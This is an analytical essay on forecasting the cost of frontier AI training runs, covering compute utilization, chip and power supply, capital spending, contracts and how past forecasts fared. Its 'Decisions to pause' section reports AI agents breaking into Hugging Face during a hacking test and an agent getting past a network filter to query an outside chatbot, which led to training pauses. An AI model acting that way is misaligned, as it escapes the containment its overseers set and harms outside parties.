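Reinforcement learning makes the final run harder to measure. The model spends much of this stage generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu's study gives a utilization for reinforcement learning of 5 to 20 percent in its main text and 1 to 10 percent in its appendix. Based on the geometric midpoints of these ranges, the same number of operations would cost about three times as much at the appendix's utilization.

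Counting operations can miss a large part of the cost when some stages of training use chips less efficiently than others. If reinforcement learning accounts for 20 percent of a run's operations at 5 percent utilization, and pre-training accounts for the rest at 25 percent, reinforcement learning takes 56 percent of the chip-hours. The growth in FLOP would then understate the growth in cost.

The cost of a model trained on synthetic data also depends on whether the model that generated the data is counted. Suppose a developer trains a large model for $200 million, never releases it, and uses it to write training data for a smaller model whose own run costs $20 million. The smaller model cost $20 million if only its own run counts, and $220 million if the large model's run counts too. If the large model supplies data for five such models, dividing its cost equally among them brings the total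 for each to $60 million. Epoch AI asks whether the larger model's computation belongs in the total but doesn't settle the question. Denain and Wu count an unreleased model as research.

Successive versions of one model pose a similar problem. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 presumably started from GPT-4o or its smaller version, and Epoch AI assumed that their added training used between 1 and 30 percent as much computation as the base model. Counting only the added training makes o3 look very cheap, while including the base model each time counts the same pre-training repeatedly. Denain and Wu include the base model once, which works for a company's total, but an analyst who wants a separate cost for every model still has to choose between the two methods.

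### Which series for which question

The final-run series is useful for questions about repeating something that already works. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is a reasonable guide to what another company would pay to rent the chips for the same run with the same recipe, but it is little help in estimating the cost of finding that recipe. The series also suits laws that set a threshold for a single model, although reinforcement learning and synthetic data make it debatable which operations count toward the threshold.

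Spending on research compute is a better measure of what it takes to stay at the frontier than the cost of the final run. The final run accounted for less than a quarter of that spending at each of the three companies Denain and Wu studied. Staff are an additional cost. Calculated from the costs Epoch AI lists, employees of all kinds account for about a quarter of the combined cost of staff and research compute at MiniMax, and slightly more at Z.ai.

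Investors and electricity planners need forecasts of total compute spending, because customers use the same data centers as researchers. Total spending can grow quickly even when a developer trains no larger models, because more people use the existing ones.

Research compute would be the most useful series to forecast for most questions about money, but there is very little data to fit. For OpenAI there is an estimate for 2024 and a projection for 2025, for Anthropic there are two half-years of data that include internal use, and for MiniMax and Z.ai there is about a year each. A trend line through two points fits them exactly, so the usual formulas can't give an error range for the growth rate.

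## What limits the growth of training costs

Company accounts cover too few years to show a reliable trend, but they do show what a developer needs before it can spend more: chips, a place to run them, and someone to pay for both. A forecaster can check whether there will be enough of each. With chip-hours split into chips and hours, the cloud-price formula for a final training run becomes

Cost = chips × hours × price per chip-hour

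The cost of a training run is the number of chips times their hourly price times the length of the run, so the growth factors of these three also multiply. If costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and run length by a factor of 1.4, the number of chips and their hourly price together grow by a factor of 2.5. When one of the three stops growing, costs grow more slowly unless another speeds up.

### How long a run can last

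The training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Epoch AI estimated this from 38 models that were each among the five largest when they came out. A longer run gets more computation out of the same chips, but chips and algorithms keep improving during the run, so a competitor that starts later with better ones can finish on the same day with a better model.

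A run therefore has an ideal length. Suppose it has to finish on a fixed date, and the useful training that a dollar of hardware can do grows at a continuous rate *g* per year. A run of *L* years has to start *L* years before that date, with technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−gL), so the useful work it does is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. In Epoch AI's analysis, algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware price-performance by a factor of 1.35. Then *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's median estimate, which has a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast algorithms improve, which may be by a factor of 2 to 6 a year.

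The calculation does not account for growing budgets. If a developer could also afford 2.4 times as much hardware for every year it waited, the ideal length of a training run would drop to about five months. Epoch AI thinks this matters less now, because developers can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run.

On the current trend, training runs will reach 8.6 months in May 2027, with a 90 percent range from August 2025 to September 2029. GPT-4.5 roughly fits this trend. It probably trained for about four months before its release in early 2025, and if run length grows 1.4 times a year from there, it will reach 8.6 months in mid-2027.

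Once training runs stop getting longer, their cost could keep growing at the same rate only if developers added chips faster. To sustain the growth of 3.4 times a year implied by Epoch AI's figures for compute and chips, the total purchase price of the hardware would have to grow 3.4 times a year, rather than the 2.4 times that is enough while runs are getting longer.

### The supply of chips

The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI, down from about 6 in 2023. Training compute is growing by a factor of 5 a year, so the largest run's share of the supply doubles every year if runs stay the same length. At that rate, a share of *s* reaches 100 percent after log₂(1/s) years.

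Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 amounted to about 16 million H100-equivalents, meaning they had the same total speed as 16 million Nvidia H100s. The largest single site at the time, Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic, had about 470,000 by Epoch AI's count, or 3 percent. If one run had used the whole campus and the share used by the largest run then doubled every year, that share would reach 6 percent at the end of 2026, then 12, 24 and 48 percent, and 96 percent at the end of 2030. Starting from 10 percent, about what OpenAI used for all its work, a run would need the entire supply in a little over three years.

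A single run's share of the world's installed computing power currently less than doubles each year, because part of the growth in training compute still comes from longer runs. Until runs reach their maximum length, the computing power of the chips in a run need only grow 3.6 times a year. If the installed total grows 2.5 times a year, the run's share grows 1.4 times a year and would take about ten years to rise from 3 percent to 100 percent. The installed total tripled in 2025, which would make the share grow even more slowly. The practical limit is well below 100 percent, because customers, experiments and competitors also need chips.

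Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. In its illustration, the two companies start at 20 percent, grow a third faster than the total, and reach about 80 percent within five years. After that, their computing power could quadruple every year only if the industry more than doubled its capital spending every year. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output, and three more doublings would take it to around 8 percent. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

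A shortage of chips can also raise the cost of a run. Epoch AI found that the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which it attributes mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. A 30 percent increase would raise the cost of a $500 million run to $650 million without adding any computation. Epoch AI also found that high-bandwidth memory grew from 52 percent of chip makers' component costs in early 2024 to 63 percent, so the price of a chip increasingly depends on the price of memory.

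Over the long run, the price per chip-hour can't stay below what it costs to own the chip. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center with recent Nvidia servers costs $8.5 billion a year, including the purchase cost spread over the equipment's life. If the data center has about as many chips per megawatt as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis, that comes to roughly 60 cents per H100-equivalent hour. The upper limit on the price is what developers can earn with the chip. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, so the company can afford to outbid others even when prices are well above cost.

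### Sites and electricity

Chips also need a building and a power supply. A gigawatt data center takes about 2.1 years to build and costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's current model. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said a gigawatt data center can cost as much as $50 billion.

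Epoch AI measures construction time from the first land clearing shown in satellite images and permits to the first evidence that the whole site can draw a gigawatt. Both dates are approximate because permits and sharp images appear only occasionally. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished.

Sites have grown almost fast enough for the largest training runs to fit in one place. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. Runs have also become longer, so the compute that the largest site can supply to a single run has grown 4.6 times a year, close to the 5-fold annual growth in training compute. Once runs stop getting longer, sites growing at 3.3 times a year will fall behind that trend. A developer could then train across several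 sites or accept slower growth in training compute.

Electricity is growing more slowly than computing power because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the doubling time of the record for power at ten months, or 2.3 times a year. The largest site in November 2026 was New Carlisle, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power, which means power for the computing hardware alone. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists these as the largest sites under construction:

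| Site | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| SpaceXAI Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

If Fairwater opens on schedule in the second quarter of 2028, the record will have grown by a factor of only about 1.7 a year from its current level. Companies could still raise that rate by enlarging sites, but they have less than two years to do it.

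Construction also falls behind schedule. Epoch AI once forecast that Fairwater, apparently the same Wisconsin site, would be fully operational by September 2027. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Planned capacity can also go to a different company. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft then partnered with the builder on an adjacent 900-megawatt site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. A forecast of the area's total capacity would have been much closer than a forecast of OpenAI's capacity there.

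### Capital spending and cash flow

Most of the money for these sites comes from large cloud companies. Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Their capital spending grew about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash left from customers' payments after running costs, grew about 23 percent. The two trends cross around the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies can't pay for further growth in construction from operating cash flow alone.

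The five companies' combined capital spending overtook their operating cash flow about when the trends implied. In the first nine months of 2026, they spent $556.9 billion on capital projects and took in $542.9 billion from operations, whereas a year earlier they had $143.5 billion left over (Ehsan 2026, *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*). Epoch AI's trends were less accurate for individual companies, implying that Alphabet's spending would overtake its cash flow in early 2027 and Meta's in the third quarter of that year. Alphabet's spending already exceeded its cash flow in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta's did in the third (Phillips 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

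So far, the companies have covered the difference by paying shareholders less and raising money. They cut share buybacks by 83 percent, to $13.6 billion, so they can't save much more there. By June 2026, they had raised $255 billion that year by selling shares and bonds, more than twice the 2025 total, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

If capital spending kept growing at 70 percent and cash flow at 23 percent, spending would reach $1.6 trillion in the first nine months of 2028 and cash flow $0.8 trillion. The companies would have to find almost $800 billion elsewhere, and investors may refuse to provide it. Meta's shares fell 7 percent after its October results, although its revenue beat expectations and it still had over $82 billion in cash and securities.

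Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Its evidence is the financing of Anthropic's plan, announced in November 2025, to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue at the time, but lenders have since provided or committed nearly all of the $50 billion.

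In the largest deal, a company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which sells the systems, covers part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and carries 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt. Google gives similar support to about $15 billion of loans for five data center sites. Working with several developers also saves time, because they already hold power connections and permits that would take time to obtain for a new site.

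The case shows that lenders will finance a developer based on its future revenue, at least when a larger company shares the risk. It is weaker evidence that they will do so at the scale planned for the next few years. Broadcom's maximum exposure on this deal is reportedly $29 billion, and its partners want the same arrangement to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. On the same terms, Broadcom could be liable for as much as $580 billion, and lenders would have to consider whether it could pay.

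Executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cloud companies without such backing, said on a panel that capital has become the primary bottleneck in AI construction, according to The Information. They sell computing and need investors to pay for it, so they have a stake in the answer. But smaller cloud companies may well run out of credit before Anthropic does. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi's reading of its IPO filing.

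### Decisions to pause

A developer with the chips, power and money for a run can also decide not to start it. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 for safety reasons. In July, a large group of its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, an agent in another training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

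A short pause saves little money, because the developer has usually committed to pay for the chips whether it uses them or not. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Two weeks of that spending is about $1.9 billion, so leaving a tenth of the capacity idle for two weeks would waste about $190 million.

A pause mainly delays cost growth. If costs grow 3.5 times a year, a two-week delay lowers the record cost expected on a given date by about 5 percent, which is negligible compared with the forecast's other errors. A six-month delay lowers it by almost half. An analyst could not have predicted either pause from past costs, and competition makes long pauses less likely. In thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

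### What signed contracts show

Contracts are better evidence of future spending than trend lines because breaking them costs money. But the totals are hard to interpret. Estimates of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly because they count different deals.

| What the total includes | Amount |
|---|---|
| Minimum purchases at mid-2026, without equipment leases | $266 billion |
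| Cloud agreements, as counted by the Wall Street Journal | About $450 billion |
| Named deals, without the three below | $517 billion |
| The same, plus SpaceXAI | $637 billion |
| All named deals, including AMD and later TPU deliveries | $782–807 billion |

The first amount and the individual deals come from Tom's Hardware, and thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's total. The figure of a little over $600 billion leaves out two deals without a fixed price, which are an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU deliveries between 2028 and 2031 and an AMD agreement worth about $20 billion. The SpaceXAI deal is worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice after the first months of 2027. The $895 billion mentioned earlier for all of Anthropic's commitments is higher still, perhaps because the filing mentions further deals without describing them.

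These contracts run as late as 2036, so a forecaster also has to spread their cost over time. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest deals with stated amounts would together cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered. Without the SpaceXAI deal, the average drops to about $66 billion. The contracts don't specify how much of this computing Anthropic will use for training.

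### OpenAI's changing plans

Company plans reach further than contracts and change more easily. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. In July, Hess (2026) reported in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* that the figure would rise to $750 billion. A presentation from the same month gave about $856 billion for computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, 43 percent more than the February figure, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

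Part of the increase may come from a difference in definitions, as Stan points out, because the February target covered only compute. The $750 billion and $856 billion figures are from the same month, which also suggests that they cover different things. Still, people with full access to the company's books produced totals that differ by about $250 billion, and none of these totals has yet been tested against actual spending.

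Even in its most ambitious plan, OpenAI expects its compute spending to grow much more slowly than it has in the past. Starting from $50 billion in 2026, spending would have to grow about 45 percent a year to total $600 billion over five years, and about 65 percent a year to total $856 billion. If it continued to triple every year, the five-year total would be about $6 trillion.

The plan also depends on money that OpenAI doesn't have. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that the company expects its revenue to grow from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, but still expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in through 2030. The $122 billion it raised in March could run out in 2028.

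Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, estimates that OpenAI's disclosed agreements add up to $614 billion of spending by 2030, assuming that every project proceeds on schedule (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, a Chinese news report). That leaves about $240 billion of the largest plan without a disclosed contract. Construction delays and cancellations could also reduce the contracted amount.

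### A forecast for the end of 2028

Consider the most expensive model released at the end of 2028. A trend forecast starts from GPT-4's $40 million and compounds for 5.8 years. A capacity forecast starts from the site. If the run lasts 8.6 months and the developer needs another two months before release, training has to begin in February 2028. The site with the most computing power on Epoch AI's schedule for that date is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Using all of its planned 1,632 megawatts, the run would cost

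1.632 GW × (8.6 ÷ 12) years × $8.5 billion per GW-year = $9.9 billion

| Forecast | Cost of the run | Power needed for 8.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Trend, 2.4 times a year | $6.4 billion | 1.1 GW |
| Trend, 3.5 times a year | $57 billion | 9.4 GW |
| Half of Hyperion | $5.0 billion | 0.8 GW |
| All of Hyperion | $9.9 billion | 1.6 GW |

The slower trend is physically easy to meet, since New Carlisle already has almost enough power for that run. The faster trend would take slightly more than the combined planned power of the five largest sites in the earlier table. Those sites belong to different companies, and some of that power won't be available in February 2028. A developer could link two sites of Hyperion's size and spend about $20 billion, but $57 billion looks out of reach for a single run by that date.

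Data center power and the length of training runs explain the gap between the two trends. The cost of using a whole data center for a given time depends mainly on its power, because the cost per gigawatt changes much less than chip speed. While the power of the largest site grows 2.3 times a year and runs get 1.4 times longer each year, the cost of a run that uses the whole site can grow 3.2 times a year, close to the faster trend's 3.5. Once runs stop getting longer, that growth falls to 2.3 times a year. The faster trend may therefore fit recent years well but be too high for 2028.

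The trend uses amortized cost, while $8.5 billion a year is the full cost of owning the site, but this difference doesn't explain the gap. If the computing hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt and loses 28 percent of its value in a year, the run uses up about $10 billion of hardware, not counting electricity, which is close to the $8.5 billion.

The capacity forecast also has large errors. The run costs $15 billion if servers last only three years, which raises the yearly cost per gigawatt to about $13 billion, and $8 billion if they last seven. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Its data covers an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing, so it could be missing a large site.

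OpenAI's plans give a similar result. If its compute spending grew 65 percent a year, it would reach about $135 billion in 2028. If half went to research, roughly as in 2025, and a tenth of that to final runs, as in 2024, OpenAI would spend about $7 billion on all its final runs that year. Anthropic would spend $7 billion to $15 billion a year on final runs under the contracts worth $103 billion a year, if two-thirds went to research and final runs took the same range of shares of that as at the three companies studied earlier. These shares are old or come from other companies, so this is only a check on the order of magnitude.

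The evidence supports a forecast of $5 billion to $10 billion better than one of $57 billion. The lower end is less secure than the upper one, because construction data can be used to estimate how large a run could be, but not whether anyone will want one that large. OpenAI chose to train GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, and it or Meta could use a gigawatt site in 2028 mostly to run experiments and serve customers. The method also works only about two years ahead, because builders have already started building most sites that could matter in 2028, but a site for 2031 may exist only as a plan.

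## Past forecasts against what happened

Several older forecasts of training costs have already reached their target dates, unlike the forecast for 2028. Scoring them requires knowing how much the most expensive run had cost by a given date. Epoch AI's list of cost estimates is the best source for this, but it has large gaps.

### The costliest run so far

GPT-4 set the record on Epoch AI's list at $40 million in March 2023. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B raised it to $50 million in July 2024, and xAI's Grok 4 raised it to $500 million in July 2025. Because the record rises in uneven steps, the same forecast can look too high in one month and too low a few months later. Growth of 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's cost gives $190 million for the end of 2024, nearly four times the record on that date. For July 2025 it gives about $300 million, well below Grok 4's cost.

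By July 2026, that trend reaches about 18 times GPT-4's cost, or $720 million, while Poleg's chart shows a rise of only about tenfold. The chart is a running maximum and Epoch AI's list ends with Grok 4, so the chart's value for July 2026 is most likely Grok 4's cost from a year before, not evidence of a slowdown. On the list's rounded figures, Grok 4 cost 12.5 times as much as GPT-4, but the unrounded ratio could be anything from 10 to 16, which is consistent with the chart.

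The list omits Anthropic's models, OpenAI's models after GPT-4, and Google's models after Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out in February 2024. It therefore includes nothing these three companies have released since that month, though the number of missing models depends on whether each version counts separately. One missing model, GPT-4.5, probably cost almost as much to train as Grok 4 and came out several months earlier. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 are consistent with a billion-dollar training run but don't confirm one.

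The highest known training cost is a lower limit on the true maximum, so a forecast below it was too low, unless the cost estimate itself is wrong. A forecast above it may have been too high, or a developer may have spent that much without disclosing it.

### OpenAI's compute trend

The earliest of these forecasts was about computation, and other people converted it into a cost. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) covered well-known systems from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from late 2017. Over that period, the computation used in the largest runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about tenfold a year. OpenAI counted operations from each system's design where it could and otherwise estimated them from the chips and training time, aiming to be right within a factor of two or three.

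OpenAI gave no end date for the trend. It thought the trend could last several more years if there was enough economic incentive, and called it a mistake to be confident that it would stop in the short term. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) quotes a more definite forecast from Greg Brockman, who told a House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware technologies.

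If training computation had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in March 2023 would have used 9 × 10^28 FLOP. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 4,000 times less.

The slowdown was visible much earlier. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening (2021)* counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. By then, staying on the trend would have required a run 100 times the size of GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Readers disputed the estimate for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. DeepMind had written that it trained the system for 14 days with 16 TPUs per agent, but it was unclear whether all 600 agents had trained for that long. If they had, AlphaStar used 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the trend had roughly held. Another reader corrected the figure to 6 × 10^22, 40 times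 lower. Epoch AI now lists 1.1 × 10^23, which supports the slowdown.

The forecast's starting point, AlphaGo Zero, is also in doubt. OpenAI's figure for its training compute comes to about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, while Epoch AI's current list has 6.5 × 10^20, about 250 times less. Epoch AI's figure looks wrong. Combined with the entry's cost of $600,000, it would mean that DeepMind got 30 times less computation per dollar than Google had a year earlier for its translation system, GNMT. OpenAI and Epoch AI nearly agree on GNMT, but a forecast that starts from GNMT still overshoots GPT-4 by a factor of about 2,000.

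### How long the trend was affordable

Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey asked how long the trend could continue before it became unaffordable. He put AlphaGo Zero's cost at about $10 million, including earlier experiments. Computation was growing tenfold every year or so, while its price fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so he calculated that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He set the most that anyone could spend at 1 percent of American GDP, or $200 billion, roughly the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Costs would reach that limit in five to six years. They would exceed what private companies could spend, with research budgets of about $20 billion each, after 3.5 to 4.5 years. Much cheaper specialised hardware could extend the trend to ten years at most.

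Carey makes a small error by subtracting the fall in prices from the number of years per tenfold increase instead of from the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting it gives 4.5 to 5.5 years to reach $200 billion. The starting cost has a larger but still modest effect. Using Epoch AI's figure of $600,000 for AlphaGo Zero's final run makes the date about a year and a half later.

Carey was right that growth had to end and that Brockman's prediction was bold, but the limit he proposed played no part in ending the trend. By mid-2024, the latest date he gave for reaching $200 billion, the most expensive known run had cost about $50 million. He had presented his dates as upper bounds and warned that growth could stop sooner, for instance if AI research proved less useful economically. Such upper bounds can be correct but of little use for predicting what a run will cost.

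### Cotra's billion dollars in 2025

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast spending on training runs for her 2020 report on when developers could afford to train AI that would transform the economy. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra assumed that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion in 2025. As Hadshar quotes her, this required spending to double about every six months, which Cotra considered consistent with recent growth and with the resources of companies such as Google.

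She estimated later spending by working backwards from what a large technology company could raise. Such a company might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value for a sufficiently promising project, so by 2040 it could spend hundreds of billions of dollars. She estimated that the whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final run's computing, which left about $100 billion for the run. About a tenth of OpenAI's spending in 2024 went to final runs, which is at the top of that 2-to-10 range. After that, she capped the cost of a run at 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP.

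Cotra's forecast for 2025 was too high by about a factor of two. On Epoch AI's current list, the record training cost when she wrote was $4 million, for OpenAI Five. She expected the record to grow 250-fold, and by July 2025 it had grown 125-fold. Her forecast was 20 times the record at the start of 2025, so the size of the error depends heavily on the month used for comparison. She also meant to include unreleased models, which she expected to be more expensive than published ones, and nobody outside the companies can check their costs.

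In 2022 she lowered her odds of a billion-dollar training run by 2025. Her conservative estimate had been $300 million, and Grok 4 cost well over that. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* used $650 million, roughly halfway between her two figures, and called the choice somewhat arbitrary. The $650 million figure was closer to Grok 4's cost than either of hers.

### The trend meets national income

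*AI and Compute*, a 2022 report by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling in training compute to an absurd point. If computing prices stayed constant, training a single model would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If computation per dollar doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027.

Chip supply set an even earlier limit. CSET assumed that data centers received 35 million AI chips a year and that each chip lasted three years. On that assumption, a model finished at the end of 2025 would need all of those chips for the full three years. If the supply estimate were off by a factor of ten, the date would move by only a year.

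June 2026 has passed, and the cost of the most expensive known training run is still almost 50,000 times smaller than American GDP in 2021. CSET argued that the trend would probably break soon, so this doesn't count against it. The report already had evidence of a break. A trillion-parameter model that Nvidia's engineers had described would have been a year behind the trend even if it had been released in October 2021.

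CSET was less successful in predicting how fast compute would grow next, which can't be inferred from showing that a very fast trend must end. It expected a gradual slowdown, with progress depending far more on efficiency than on massive increases in computation. Growth did slow, but only from a doubling every 3.4 months to one every 5.2 months. The second figure is Epoch AI's estimate for frontier language models since 2020, and it still means fivefold growth each year.

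The CSET report also considered a hypothetical GPT-4, 100 times the size of GPT-3, and calculated that training it would take at least 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP and about $200 million. The estimate was surprisingly good. The real GPT-4 used about half that computation and cost an estimated $78 million at cloud prices. But CSET's hypothetical model had 17.5 trillion parameters, while Fortune (2024) says reports on the real one range from 1 trillion to 1.8 trillion. OpenAI presumably used the computation to train a smaller model on more text.

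### A tournament of superforecasters

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests, how much the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. About 30 answered, with a median of $35 million and a range of $10 million to $70 million.

GPT-4's cost passed the superforecasters' median forecast within five months of the tournament's end. The most expensive model published before the end of 2024 cost $50 million, so by that measure the forecast was still decent. But the question covered experiments, including those on unreleased models. GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025 after three to five months of training, so OpenAI had probably spent much of the money in 2024. By Epoch AI's figures, that run cost about $390 million, which would make the median too low by a factor of 11.

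Their longer-range forecast was much less accurate. Hadshar reports that the medians for 2024 and 2050 imply a doubling of spending every 8.4 years. At that rate, the largest experiment would cost about $300 million by 2050. Grok 4 cost more than that in 2025.

The teams' written reasons help explain their low forecasts. Some forecasters thought that costs had been stuck around $10 million for years, and one team expected a shortage of text to keep GPT-4 from being much larger than existing models. Another team cited the limit in Carey's note, which was that the trend would have reached $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, beyond any company's budget. This was a sound reason to reject tenfold annual growth, but it didn't justify forecasting almost no growth.

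### Where "$233 billion by 2040" comes from

The figure of $233 billion by 2040 comes from Epoch AI's 2023 report, which Ben Cottier wrote before the larger cost study. The $233 billion is 1 percent of American GDP in 2021, a threshold he adopted from Cotra rather than derived from a trend. He gave four forecasts of the year in which the most expensive training run would exceed it.

| Starting cost | Growth per year | Threshold passed | 90% range |
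|---|---|---|---|
| $3.27 million in mid-2022 | 3.1 times | 2032 | 2031 to 2036 |
| $200 million in 2025 | 2.0 times | 2036 | 2032 to 2065 |
| $380 million in 2025 | 1.6 times | 2040 | 2033 to 2062 |
| $3.27 million in mid-2022 | 1.6 times | 2047 | 2035 to 2071 |

The first and last rows extrapolate from Minerva, a Google model from June 2022 that was the most expensive in Cottier's data. The first uses the report's growth rate for all systems, and the last uses its rate for large-scale ones. For the middle rows, Cottier used his judgment, raising the starting cost to correct for biases in his estimates and lowering the growth rate because he expected spending to slow. The 2036 answer was his own view, and the 2040 answer also gave weight to other people's views. He warned that both relied partly on intuition.

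The forecast of 2040 had a 29-year range, and quoting the year alone makes it seem far more precise than it was. The central year also depends on how it is calculated. Simple arithmetic with the numbers in the third row gives the end of 2038, and Cottier suspected that his simulation caused the difference of about a year.

It is too early to check the forecast year, but the starting points can be tested. The faster trend, extended from Minerva, gave about $60 million for the beginning of 2025, when the record was $50 million. For mid-2025 it gave about $100 million, a fifth of Grok 4's cost. The slower trend gave $13 million, about a fortieth of Grok 4's cost. Cottier's adjusted figure of $380 million for 2025 came closest to that cost, and its 90 percent range, from $55 million to $1.5 billion, included it. His judgment therefore predicted the level better than either regression. It is still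 unclear whether he was also right to expect growth of only 1.6 times a year, because the list has no costs after July 2025.

### Amodei's larger runs

Dario Amodei could see Anthropic's own plans, which outside analysts couldn't. In August 2023, according to Fortune, he suggested that models costing more than $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model." The 2024 remark that Cottier and colleagues cite also covered later runs, but ambiguously: "up to ten billion-dollar training runs in the next two years." That could mean ten runs at $1 billion each or, as his earlier remark suggests, runs of up to $10 billion.

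His 2023 forecasts for 2024 and 2025 were both 20 times too high compared with published models. The most expensive one had cost $50 million to train by the end of 2024 and $500 million by the end of 2025. If GPT-4.5 counts toward 2024, the forecast for that year was two or three times too high.

The larger problem is that "cost" is ambiguous. Cottier and colleagues take Amodei to mean amortized cost, but buying GPT-4's hardware had already cost $800 million. The roughly 63,000 chips behind GPT-4.5 would have cost about $3.8 billion, assuming $30,000 per chip and the standard factors for servers and networking. If Amodei meant the purchase price of the cluster, his forecast for 2024 was right.

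Company accounts offer a partial check on the predicted $10 billion run. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on all its computing in 2025, and a projection put OpenAI's research computing at about $9 billion. By these figures, neither company could have used $10 billion worth of computing on one run that year, so the prediction failed for both, even though their individual runs are secret. The accounts can't rule out such a run at Google, whose AI costs are hard to separate from its other spending.

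### A billion dollars by 2027 and a gigawatt in 2028

Cottier and colleagues forecast a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027. Grok 4 was above their cost trend when it came out, but the next run to set a record would need to cost twice as much as Grok 4 to reach a billion dollars.

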